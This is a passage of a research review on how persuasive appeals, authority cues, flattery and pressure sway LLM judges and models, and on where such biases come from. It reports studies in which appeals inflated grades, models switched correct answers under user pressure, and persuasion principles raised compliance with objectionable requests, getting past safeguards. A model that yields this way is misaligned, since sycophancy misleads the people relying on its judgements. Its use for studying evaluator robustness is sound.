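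The appendix also describes an "authority-driven backfire", in which prestigious sources push models further away from the counterclaim, but this is probably a sign error. The models had agreed with many of the absolute claims at first, so lower agreement meant that the counterclaim had persuaded them. The discussion of backfire seems to use scores that do not account for this. For instance, Grok's score for the ketogenic diet is −2.00 in the text but +2.00 in the figure that the text describes. In the corrected averages, only five of the 48 combinations of model and claim are negative, the lowest at −0.16, and Qi and Lerman conclude in the main text that there was no consistent backfire.

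Authority seems to have mattered more to some models than to others. Qi and Lerman took the two weakest kinds of evidence and counted how often a professor or the WHO produced a larger shift than a Reddit user or a dietitian. Averaged over the 12 claims, this happened in 75% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 34% for Llama. Llama often shifted a lot regardless of the source. On the claim that stretching before exercise doesn't help, a Reddit user with a pilot study moved it six points, the full length of the scale. The study had no condition in which the counterclaim came without a source, so it is impossible to say how much of these shifts, if any, was due to credibility.

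The evidence descriptions could also be ambiguous. The strongest one for stretching reported a causal link between stretching and "athletic performance and injury incidence" without specifying whether stretching helped or harmed. A careful reader could take that as support for either side, so a model's weak response to it may have been correct.

GPT-4o's results modestly match the effect of expertise found in human research. The experiment can't show whether the effect depends on the same conditions as it does in people, because it never varied how much the models thought, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode switched off. The contrast between source and evidence also differed somewhat from the one in the Missouri experiment, where students heard eight developed arguments. Here, one sentence described the evidence and a few words named the source, so under the unimodel, a hurried reader should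 use both.

The models in this experiment came closest to acting as judges, since they rated statements on a scale. But they rated how much they agreed with a health claim, so they were still assessing whether it was true. A teacher can disagree with an essay's conclusion and still give it a high mark. To test a model as a judge, researchers would have to ask it to mark the same essay with and without the WHO's name on it.

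## Flattery, obligation, consensus and pity as influences on machine scores

An expert's endorsement is some evidence that an answer is right, whereas a compliment to the marker or a story of hardship is not, though either can make a human marker more lenient. Psychologists usually explain the effect of such appeals by what the receiver wants or feels. *Toward personalized persuasive social robots for behavior change in healthcare* summarises Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, which include the obligation to return a favour, the desire to act in line with earlier commitments, the tendency to do what others do, and a readiness to be persuaded by people one likes. Pity is not one of these principles, but appeals to it also depend on what the receiver feels.

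A machine judge may have none of these motives, which would weaken the explanation for some appeals more than others. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished between taking a group's opinion as evidence and going along with the group to meet its expectations. A claim that most people agree could therefore influence a judge as evidence, even if the judge has no wish to belong. Compliments, favours and hardship have no bearing on whether a piece of mathematics is correct, so a judge that treated every appeal purely as evidence should ignore them and respond only to expert approval and wide agreement.

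### Seven appeals to a mathematics grader

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, found a rather different order. They took up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors of arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen LLM judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5, replying with a number only. The researchers then added one of seven appeals to each solution and had the judges score it again:

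- Consistency: the judge has given similar solutions high scores before.
- Reciprocity: the writer has worked hard to make the solution clear and hopes for fair treatment in return.
- Identity: approving the solution suits the judge's nature as a logical model.
- Authority: an expert has checked the solution.
- Flattery: the judge has the expertise to appreciate the reasoning.
- Majority: most people agree with the solution.
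- Pity: the solution has flaws, but the writer did their best in difficult circumstances.

For four of the judges, Hwang and colleagues counted how often an appeal raised the average score on a benchmark, which gives 24 cases per appeal. They averaged the gains over only the cases where the score rose. The last two columns of the table below show averages of all the published changes, including the decreases.

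| Appeal | Cases in which scores rose | Mean gain, successful cases | Mean change, all 24 cases | Mean change, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 22 | 3.55% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| Reciprocity | 23 | 2.34% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Identity | 20 | 2.33% | 1.8% | −0.1% |
| Authority | 18 | 2.49% | 1.5% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% | 0.4% | −1.1% |
| Majority | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% | −4.5% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% | −1.8% |

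Appeals to reciprocity raised scores almost every time, while claims of majority support, which could count as evidence, usually did not. But the effects were small. The faulty solutions averaged about 3.5 out of 5 before any appeal, so even the 3.55% gain for consistency is only about an eighth of a point. The judges' more serious failing was scoring wrong solutions that high before any appeal, although the marking criteria also rewarded clarity and completeness.

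Hwang and colleagues give no margins of error. If an appeal had no effect, random variation would raise the score in about 12 of 24 cases, so the result for majority claims matches chance and the result for flattery is close to it. The results also depend on which four judges the count includes. Pity raised scores in 7 of the 24 cases in the table, but in 21 of 24 for the four Llama judges, which the count leaves out.

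Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Scores from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rose in 25 of 42 cases, compared with 18 of 42 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Hwang and colleagues also describe GPT-4o as more susceptible than GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o's scores rose in only 14 of 42 cases and fell in 28. The majority claim lowered its scores on all six benchmarks. GPT-4o therefore responded to the appeals, but mostly in the opposite direction to what theories of human persuasion predict. A marker could reasonably deduct points for attempted manipulation, and Hwang and colleagues say an ideal judge might do so.

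Three further tests used a single judge, Qwen2.5 14B. The first combined appeals in pairs. Consistency and identity together raised the judge's scores by 7.8% on average, compared with 2.4% and 1.5% separately. This is twice the sum of the separate effects, although it is the largest increase among 21 possible pairs.

In the second test, the judge compared two solutions, only one of which carried an appeal. The appeal to consistency raised that solution's win rate from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from comparisons that had been ties, since the other solution's win rate fell by only half a point.

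The third test changed the judge's prompt in two ways. A warning to ignore persuasion weakened some appeals, including consistency and pity, but not identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to explain its evaluation tended to strengthen the appeals, apparently because it included the persuasive language in its justification. The dual-process theories predict that thinking has the opposite effect. However, the test used only one benchmark, on which no single appeal had raised this judge's scores by more than 1.8%, or 0.06 points, so there was very little persuasion for a warning to remove.

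### Controls and newer judges

Hwang and colleagues compared each altered solution with the original. They report no control in which they added a neutral sentence, but length alone may not matter much. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an automated scoring system by adding a rephrasing of the question's scenario to the responses, which made them 77% longer but left the average score effectively unchanged.

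A more serious problem is that the appeals also describe the solution. The reciprocity sentences describe it as clear, which was one of the marking criteria, and well organised. The pity sentences mention that it has flaws. A judge with no sense of obligation or sympathy might therefore raise the solution's score after the first description and lower it after the second. This can't be the whole explanation, because the authority and majority sentences also recommend the solution, and GPT-4o's scores fell after both. Isolating obligation would require a control sentence that praises the solution equally without asking for anything in return.

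*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain explanations with arguments that each used one of 41 persuasion techniques. The explanations and arguments accompanied answers to questions about images, and 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether the answers were correct.

The study included correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it could separate two effects that a test with only faulty solutions cannot. An appeal might make a judge worse at telling right from wrong, or it might make the judge more lenient towards everything. Signal detection theory measures these separately:

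d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means more leniency. The judges' average rejection rates give these values:

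| Accompanying text | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

Plain explanations and persuasive text both made the judges more lenient without clearly changing their ability to discriminate, and persuasive techniques added nothing to the effect of a plain explanation. Three models, two of them also judges, rated how rhetorical each technique was, and the ratings did not correlate with how much the technique misled the judges. Threats, rated the most rhetorical, misled the judges about as much as densely presented information, rated the least rhetorical. Explanations with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter.

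These results suggest that judges respond mainly to apparent support for the answer, regardless of any accompanying social pressure. The evidence is indirect for Hwang and colleagues' appeals, which are single sentences that give no reasons for a particular answer. It is also unclear how far this holds for the strongest judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though explanations misled Luna on a separate dataset.

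Nobody seems to have repeated the mathematics test on judges released since 2025. The closest test with a neutral baseline concerns a tabletop role-playing game. In *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models whether a player's action required a dice roll. GPT-5.4 got 8.3% of these rulings wrong when the player described the action neutrally, 19.0% when the player claimed expertise, and 43.1% when the player gave a plausible but irrelevant reason it would succeed.

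Newer models were not consistently better. The overall error rate was 14.3% for GPT-5, 18.2% for GPT-5.4 and 7.2% for GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 5 did slightly better than both. Chen and colleagues did not test flattery, obligation or pity, so the evidence on those appeals still comes mostly from older models.

### Challenges after a verdict

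The consistency appeal in the mathematics study relied on earlier judgements that the judge had no record of making. Challenging a judge after it has given a verdict is closer to the human situation, because the verdict is in the conversation. *Stability vs. Manipulability* did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each compared 100 pairs of chatbot responses and then received a follow-up message.

Without pressure, only 2 of 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. When the researchers argued for the response that the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, and 74% changed when they claimed that experts disagreed with the judge. Among the reversals with available human preferences, 64% moved away from the response that people had preferred.

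Judges that changed their verdict usually gave new reasons that had little in common with the old ones. *Stability vs. Manipulability* interprets this as rationalisation. It may be, but a judge that changed its verdict because it noticed a mistake would also need different reasons to defend the other response.

All this resembles conformity, but a second test makes that interpretation doubtful. This time the challenger argued for a response chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the verdict. Judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, and they ended up with the response the challenger favoured 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request. These rates imply that judges abandoned about 18% of their verdicts when the challenger disagreed and about 21% when the challenger agreed.

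A person who conforms moves towards the other person's opinion, but these judges seem to have treated any challenge as a sign that something was wrong. Since there were only two responses, changing their verdict meant picking the other one. The 18% is far below the 49% in the first test, and the study does not explain the difference.

People should be harder to persuade once they have committed to an answer. Deutsch and Gerard found that students conformed less to a group's wrong judgements when they had first written down their own. The machine judges' stability under neutral questioning is poor evidence of a similar effect, because the researchers had set them to produce nearly the same output each time. A better test would present the same argument to a judge that has already taken a position and to one that has not.

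*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) reports a similar comparison. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and were then shown a different answer, with full reasoning, from another model. The models accepted the rival answer 56.1% of the time when it was presented as a user's follow-up, and chose it 43.6% of the time when they judged the two answers side by side. If commitment affected models as it does people, they would have accepted the rival answer less often in the follow-up than in the side-by-side judgment, but only GPT-4o mini did.

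But the follow-up also involved a user who disagreed, and a tendency to please the user could have outweighed any commitment. The appeal-court experiment by Suttle and Lillis separated these two influences somewhat better. Seeing their own earlier verdict made GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-chat less likely to change it, which is consistent with commitment, but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to change it.

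The manner of the challenge made an even larger difference in Kim and Khashabi's study. A casual, confident statement of the rival answer, with no reasons, succeeded 84.5% of the time, while a formal request to assess the same bare answer succeeded 24.1%. The models may have treated the casual version as an instruction, which would explain their compliance without assuming that they sought approval. They accepted the casual challenge more often when their first answer had been wrong (92.9%) than when it had been right (75.7%).

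### "Parahuman" behaviour

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found that classic principles of influence raised three reasoning models' average compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%. The researchers call this susceptibility "parahuman", meaning that the models respond to social pressure much as people do, but they do not credit the models with subjective experience. According to PsyPost's *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the term means that the models act as if they had human motivations, such as wanting to fit in. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, Lennart Meincke said the result was interesting because the models "obviously don't have a lived or shared experience".

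Their evidence is stronger than the mathematics study's in that each persuasive message had a control of similar length, tone and context. However, agreeing to a request is different from scoring a text, because a model can comply without changing its view of anything, while an inflated score is itself a wrong judgement.

The term "parahuman" reasonably describes the similar effects that appeals have on machines and people, and it suggests that the effect in machines comes from training on human material. It doesn't explain how an appeal changes the response. Human motives could still help researchers find out, because each predicts when an appeal should weaken, though a machine judge might reproduce that pattern without feeling anything.

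| Appeal | When it should weaken, if the motive explains it | Test on a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Somebody else received the favour | Describe the writer's effort as a service to another reader |
| Flattery | The flatterer plainly wants something | Make the request for a high score explicit |
| Majority, through a wish to belong | Nobody will know the answer | State that the score will remain private |
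| Pity | The writer caused the hardship | Change the cause of the hardship and nothing else |
| Consistency | The earlier judgement was somebody else's | Attribute the earlier scores to another grader |

Each test would also need neutral sentences of the same length, and the description of the solution would have to stay the same throughout.

The last test would be especially informative because consistency had the largest effect on the mathematics graders. A judge that starts each case afresh has no access to its earlier scores, so it may treat a claim about them as evidence that a competent grader approved of similar work. If the claim raised the score just as much when it described another grader's scores, a desire to be consistent would not be needed to explain the effect.

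## Imitation of human text as the origin of these biases

A model used as a judge may give a higher mark to an answer that flatters it, even if it has no wish to be liked, because it learned to write from people who do. Human writing is full of people who defer to experts, follow crowds and return favours, and a model trained to continue such writing could pick up the same tendencies. This explanation is plausible, but there are two different ways a model could learn from text to respond to an expert's name.

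### Two routes from text to a cue effect

In pretraining, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

Suppose that a collection of stories contains two kinds of sentence equally often. One begins "The specialist told him to stop taking the tablets, so he" and continues with "stopped" 80% of the time and "refused" 20% of the time. The other begins "A man on the bus told him to stop taking the tablets, so he", and the percentages are reversed. A model whose predictions don't depend on who gave the advice does best by assigning 50% to each word, for an average loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms). A model that distinguishes the specialist from the man on the bus can reduce this to 0.50, so training favours weights that respond to the source.

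This can happen even if the specialist is wrong. In this first route, the model copies how people react to specialists, and it would learn the same reaction from stories in which every specialist was a fraud.

The second route is learning which sources are actually reliable. A news report may quote a geologist and a hotel owner on whether a volcano will erupt, then describe what happened. If geologists are right more often, a model will predict the later paragraphs better by giving the geologist more weight. The same applies across documents, since other texts are more likely to agree with an encyclopedia than with an anonymous forum post. A model that learned this way would have something close to Chaiken's rule that experts are right, and would have learned it from much the same kind of experience as people do.

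Either route could make a judge respond to experts and majorities, but only copying human text would explain why it also responds to favours, compliments and hardship. Hwang and colleagues found that appeals to reciprocity strongly affected their mathematics graders, which fits copying better, although those appeals also praised the solutions.

The routes make different predictions about a prestigious but unreliable source. Suppose a professor choosing between two answers has been right in only 20% of earlier cases. If a judge tracks reliability, her endorsement should count against an answer, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter. If the judge copies human reactions, its response should depend on what people in similar texts do. They might trust the professor less or keep deferring to her title, but few would choose the other answer because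 of her endorsement.

If a judge kept deferring to the professor, the result would be inconclusive, because the judge might have learned in training that professors are usually right but be unable to use a new record in the prompt. Some models in the binder experiment may have had this problem, since they could identify the more accurate observer but ignored the observers' records.

### How a model can learn which source to believe

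*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that ordinary training can produce the second route on a small scale. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with aliases, random strings such as "xyz". They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two kinds of short text. Definitions stated whom an alias stood for, for example that xyz was Cleopatra. Questions and answers gave facts about the alias, for example that xyz was a queen.

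Each definition carried one of two tags, also random strings, which stood for two sources. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the second tag always contradicted them. In a second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, but it later answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had carried the first tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions.

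Because the tags were random, neither tag had any prestige, and no text showed anyone deferring to them. The model could only have learned from how well each tag's definitions agreed with the rest of the data. The effect also appeared weakly in a much smaller model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it does not depend on human writing.

A model that learns which sources are usually reliable can still trust them when they are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often each tag correctly indicated whether a definition was true. When the tags were uninformative, the model did not distinguish between them. When the tags were correct for 95% of the people, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source.

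When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions under a tag it had never seen than with those under the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained, but for that kind of question, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to rely on the reliable one.

The experiment also differs from judging because it concerns what a model stores in its weights, whereas the expert's name is usually in a judge's prompt. When the researchers put the definitions in the prompt with the questions, the model used them, but the tags no longer changed what it learned later. The data were artificial, and the researchers can only partly explain the mechanism.

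Replacing the tags in this design with two invented institutes could separate the two routes. In the training documents, everybody would defer to the first institute, which is always wrong, and ignore the second, which is always right. After training, a model that copies reactions should favour the first institute's claims, and a model that tracks reliability should favour the second's.

### Playing the part of an examiner

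Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a way to connect predicting what a character will do with the separate task of giving a verdict. In their view, a chatbot plays a character. A hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such a character plausibly would, given the writing it has learned from. The character may appear to have beliefs and feelings, but the model underneath does not have them.

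Shanahan and colleagues add that the model does not settle on one character in advance. They illustrate this with a chatbot playing twenty questions. When the chatbot reveals the object it was supposedly thinking of, the user can regenerate that reply and may get a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because the model never chose an object and only kept its answers consistent. They suggest that the model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far.

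Imitation of human text would explain how a compliment could influence a machine evaluator's score even though the system cannot feel pleased. If the prompt describes an experienced examiner and the essay praises the examiner's insight, the system is most likely to give the score that an examiner in such a text would give.

But examiners in books can also take offence at flattery, so the role-play view can explain GPT-4o, which mostly gave flattering solutions lower marks, as easily as the judges that gave them higher ones. To get a prediction from this view, a researcher has to specify the judge's character beforehand. She could describe the judge as vain in one prompt and incorruptible in another, and check whether the same compliment has different effects. She could also describe it as a scoring program, since people seldom write about programs that give in to flattery.

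Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. If the biases come from imitating human text, we might expect base models to have them already.

### The cross-tuning experiment

Early comparisons suggested that they mostly did not. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested three biases from research on human reasoning. In the decoy effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than an existing one makes people more likely to choose the existing one. In the certainty effect, people prefer a sure gain to a risky one with a higher expected value. In belief bias, people accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable.

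Tuned models showed much more bias than their base models in most tests. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the maximum bias in the direction humans show, the certainty score rose from 0.00 in GPT-3 to 0.24 and 0.67 in two later versions, and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral. These results suggested that instruction tuning and training on human feedback contributed to the biases, but *Instructed to Bias* left open whether this later training had created them or brought out something already present.

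Itzhak returned to the question two years later in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which used a method called cross-tuning. The researchers tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Developers had originally tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. The researchers repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models.

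If the biases come from instruction data, models tuned on the same data should have similar biases, whereas if they come from pretraining, models with the same base should. To find out, the researchers measured 32 biases in each model. Thirty came from the benchmark that Kraishan later used, with 1,000 test cases for each, and the other two came from the 2023 study. Each model's 32 scores formed a profile called its bias vector. A second, more detailed profile contained 6,000 scores, covering 200 scenarios for each of the 30 benchmark biases.

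The researchers then grouped the profiles by base model or by instruction data and measured how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, with *a* as its average distance from others in its group and *b* as its average distance from the other group,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

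| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Chosen by a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping the models by base model worked better than grouping them by instruction data, and about as well as letting an algorithm group them without either label. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments.

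The comparison supports the view that the base model matters more than the instruction data, but sharing either one makes models only a little more alike. On the 32-bias profiles, models with the same base were on average about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base, and models with the same instruction data were about 4% closer. Much of each profile must come from something else, and part of that is chance. OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 with three different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the tendency to favour existing arrangements.

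Individual biases also followed the base model to very different degrees, as these averages over three seeds show.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Bandwagon effect | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The framing effect clearly varied with the base model, but the bandwagon effect, the closest of the 32 biases to a persuasion cue, did not. It also differed less between combinations than between some seeds, so the overall result is weak evidence about where a judge's deference to majorities comes from. Most of the 32 are decision-making biases, and no test asked a model to grade a text that contained an appeal.

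The two models in this experiment also differ in more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger than OLMo and has a different architecture, so some of the grouping could come from those differences, just as some position bias comes from the transformer's design.

Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this with six models that other groups had tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, which are similar in size and design. On the scenario profiles, grouping by base model again gave a higher silhouette score than grouping by instruction data (0.096 against 0.014). But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect result could not have met the study's 5% significance threshold.

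To save computing time, the researchers tuned OLMo and T5 with a low-rank method, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The resulting models achieved at least 85% of the usual improvement on a test of general knowledge, but their bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original tuned models (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5). If low-rank tuning changes biases less than full tuning does, it would exaggerate the influence of pretraining. The Llama 2 and Mistral models, which had full tuning, make this less likely. All these models are small and old by current standards. The experiment also swapped instruction data, so it can't show what preference data would have done.

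The two studies by Itzhak and colleagues conflict less than their titles suggest. The 2023 study measured how strong the biases were before and after tuning, and the 2025 study measured which tuned models had similar patterns of bias. The results would both be right if tuning strengthens tendencies that differ from one base model to another.

### Biases that run against the human direction

Even if the biases come from pretraining, the cause may not be imitation of people. A model that copies human reactions should be biased in the same direction as people. The OLMo models with both kinds of tuning had negative scores for belief bias on valid arguments, meaning they accepted valid arguments with believable conclusions less often than valid arguments about made-up objects, while people tend to do the opposite. This reversal persisted when the instruction data changed and did not appear in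 the T5 models, so it seems to come from OLMo's pretraining or design, but not from copying how people reason.

OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 also reversed the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own. Its scores were −0.49, −0.49 and −0.66 across the three seeds. This result is less certain because the original OLMo, with full tuning on similar data, scored −0.01.

Some reversals have simpler explanations. The GPT-3 base model had negative scores for the decoy effect because it almost always chose the last option, regardless of what it was. Flan-T5 had a negative score on one version of the test because it already chose the more expensive product nearly every time, so adding a decoy could hardly make that choice more common. These are failures to do the task, so they don't support the imitation explanation and are only weak evidence against it.

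Kraishan's newer models are harder to dismiss, since most of their biases also ran against the human direction. Imitation might still explain this, because human text contains advice as well as examples of behaviour. Management books warn readers not to put more money into a failing project, and a model might have copied the warning instead of the behaviour. But if a model can copy either one, imitation doesn't predict the direction of a bias unless we know which is more common in the training data. OLMo's pretraining data are public, so a researcher could count how many passages show people committing a given error and how many advise against it, then predict the direction of the bias before testing the model.

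### Base models in plain text and in chat

Comparisons of base and tuned models depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Two 2026 papers with Prakhar Gupta as first author reached nearly opposite conclusions from such comparisons. Both used multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B", and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one in the cue.

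The first paper, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), found that four of five base models almost never followed the cues. The Llama 3.1 base model changed 11 answers, while the tuned version changed about 5,950. Only Qwen's base model changed as many answers as its tuned version. In OLMo-2, cues overturned 5.3% of correct answers before instruction tuning and 57.7% after. The researchers concluded that training after pretraining largely shapes susceptibility to the cues.

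The second, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, October 2026), found that most base models do follow cues when the question is in plain text. Chat format wraps a prompt in markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, which base models have had little or no training to handle. Four of six base models seldom answered correctly in that format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon when a cue was added. When the base and tuned versions both read plain text, tuning lowered cue-following significantly in four of the six models. Tuning raised cue-following in OLMo-2 from 33% to 43%, but this increase was no longer significant when the researchers scored the text the models wrote.

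*Instructed to Bias* had contained a hint of the same problem. Showing the Mistral base model a few examples of the answer format raised its certainty score from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's 0.29 without examples. But examples made little difference to the other base models, so the answer format doesn't explain everything.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* also shows that a little training can produce cue-following in chat. After tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant replies that contained no cues, the Llama base model followed cues in chat format at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. Changing the prompt had part of the same effect, as adding eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of cue-following from 22% to 69% on a set of test items.

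On a larger set of questions, the researchers compared these turns with the same text written as questions and answers, without the user and assistant labels. Among questions that the model answered correctly after both introductions, it followed the cue 46% of the time with the labels and never without them. We would expect this on the role-play view, since the labels cast the model as an assistant talking to a user, and assistants tend to be accommodating. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and a control meant to test the labels alone was inconclusive.

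Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the mechanism for following cues comes from pretraining. A transformer's attention is divided among many heads, each passing its own selection of information between tokens. In three of the five models the researchers examined, resetting just eight heads to the output they gave without the cue restored 69% to 92% of the answers lost when the cue was added. Copying the base model's weights for the key heads into the tuned model hardly changed its behaviour, as we would expect if tuning had left those heads mostly unchanged. But the same heads played only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions, so they may matter less when a judge writes out an assessment.

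### What pretraining data now contain

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed the behaviour through training by testing 741 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from 30 lines of development. Each checkpoint read a short moral story, such as one about a person who put peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, added a user's opinion or a neutral remark, and measured whether the model's second verdict changed.

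In most model lines, models already yielded to users after pretraining alone. Later training raised or lowered how much they yielded, by a median of 11 percentage points for opposing opinions. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a larger role for later training in the biases it measured. The share of biased answers rose from 17.8% in a pretrained model to 35.8% after instruction tuning and 51.5% after the last stage of training.

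But pretraining data no longer consists only of human writing. In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just when the developers added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining. The July paper mentions a similar possibility for Qwen, whose developers used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. These base models may have learned to follow cues partly by imitating assistants. Instruction-style text does not always have this effect, since Apertus had some in its pretraining data but yielded little to cues until instruction tuning.

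Huang and Cai also found that models built on the same base model yield to pressure on different questions. They tried to reduce the error left after using answers given without pressure to predict where each released model would yield most. In six models that shared a base with others, the base model's pattern of yielding removed at most 15% of this remaining error for opposing opinions. The pattern from an earlier checkpoint of the released model, taken after preference training, removed 85% to 98%.

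This does not necessarily contradict the cross-tuning result, because the two studies measured different things. A base model could give the models trained from it a broadly similar profile over 32 biases, while later training determined which particular questions they yield on. Consistent with this, the advantage of grouping by base model in the cross-tuning study was smaller for the detailed scenario scores than for the 32 bias averages.

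A capable base model trained only on text from before chatbots would be a cleaner test of imitation. Among the models tested so far, GPT-3, from 2020, is about the closest. It showed almost no certainty effect or belief bias, but it was also poor at the logic problems, and later versions became more biased as they became more accurate. A believable conclusion is unlikely to distort a model's judgement of an argument it can't follow, so GPT-3's low bias scores don't show that human text lacks these biases.

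## Preference training as the origin of these biases

Preference training could give a machine evaluator biases that training on human writing alone would not. If people tend to pick long, tidy or agreeable responses, a reward model fitted to their choices can learn to score those features highly, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to produce them. That language model may later be used as an LLM judge.

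### From choices to scores

Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by comparing them in pairs. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In the example about why the sky is blue, the answer about scattering scored 1.8 and the answer about the sea scored −0.6. The difference is 2.4, so the formula predicts that people will choose the scattering answer 92% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

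Now suppose that two responses differ only in that one sets out its points as a list, and that people choose the list 65.5% of the time. The best-fitting score for having a list is the w that satisfies

1 / (1 + e^−w) = 0.655, so w = ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64

The formula reproduces the 65.5% figure exactly. But an evaluator that simply picks the higher score will choose the list every time, even though people only mildly prefer it.

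The rule can also let format outweigh quality. Suppose people would choose one plain answer over another 60% of the time, which is a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the worse answer is rewritten as a list, its score rises by 0.64 and it wins every comparison, although people would still choose the better answer 44% of the time. The rule exaggerates the human tilt because it always picks the more probable answer. An evaluator that chose at random, with the formula's probabilities, would reproduce the tilt exactly, though its verdict on any one pair would depend partly on chance.

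A feature can earn a high score even when no rater cares about it. If raters always choose the more accurate answer, and the answer with more technical terms is more accurate in 60% of pairs, a reward model that cannot check accuracy will give technical terms a score of about 0.41. It has learned a rule of thumb much as Chaiken thinks people do, from cases in which the cue and the quality occurred together.

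### Length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared machine evaluators' preferences with people's on five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (validating the user's opinion). For each of 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to have less of it, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both versions. In an answer about exercise, the jargon version referred to "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of "healthy blood pressure".

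Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The study used two measures:

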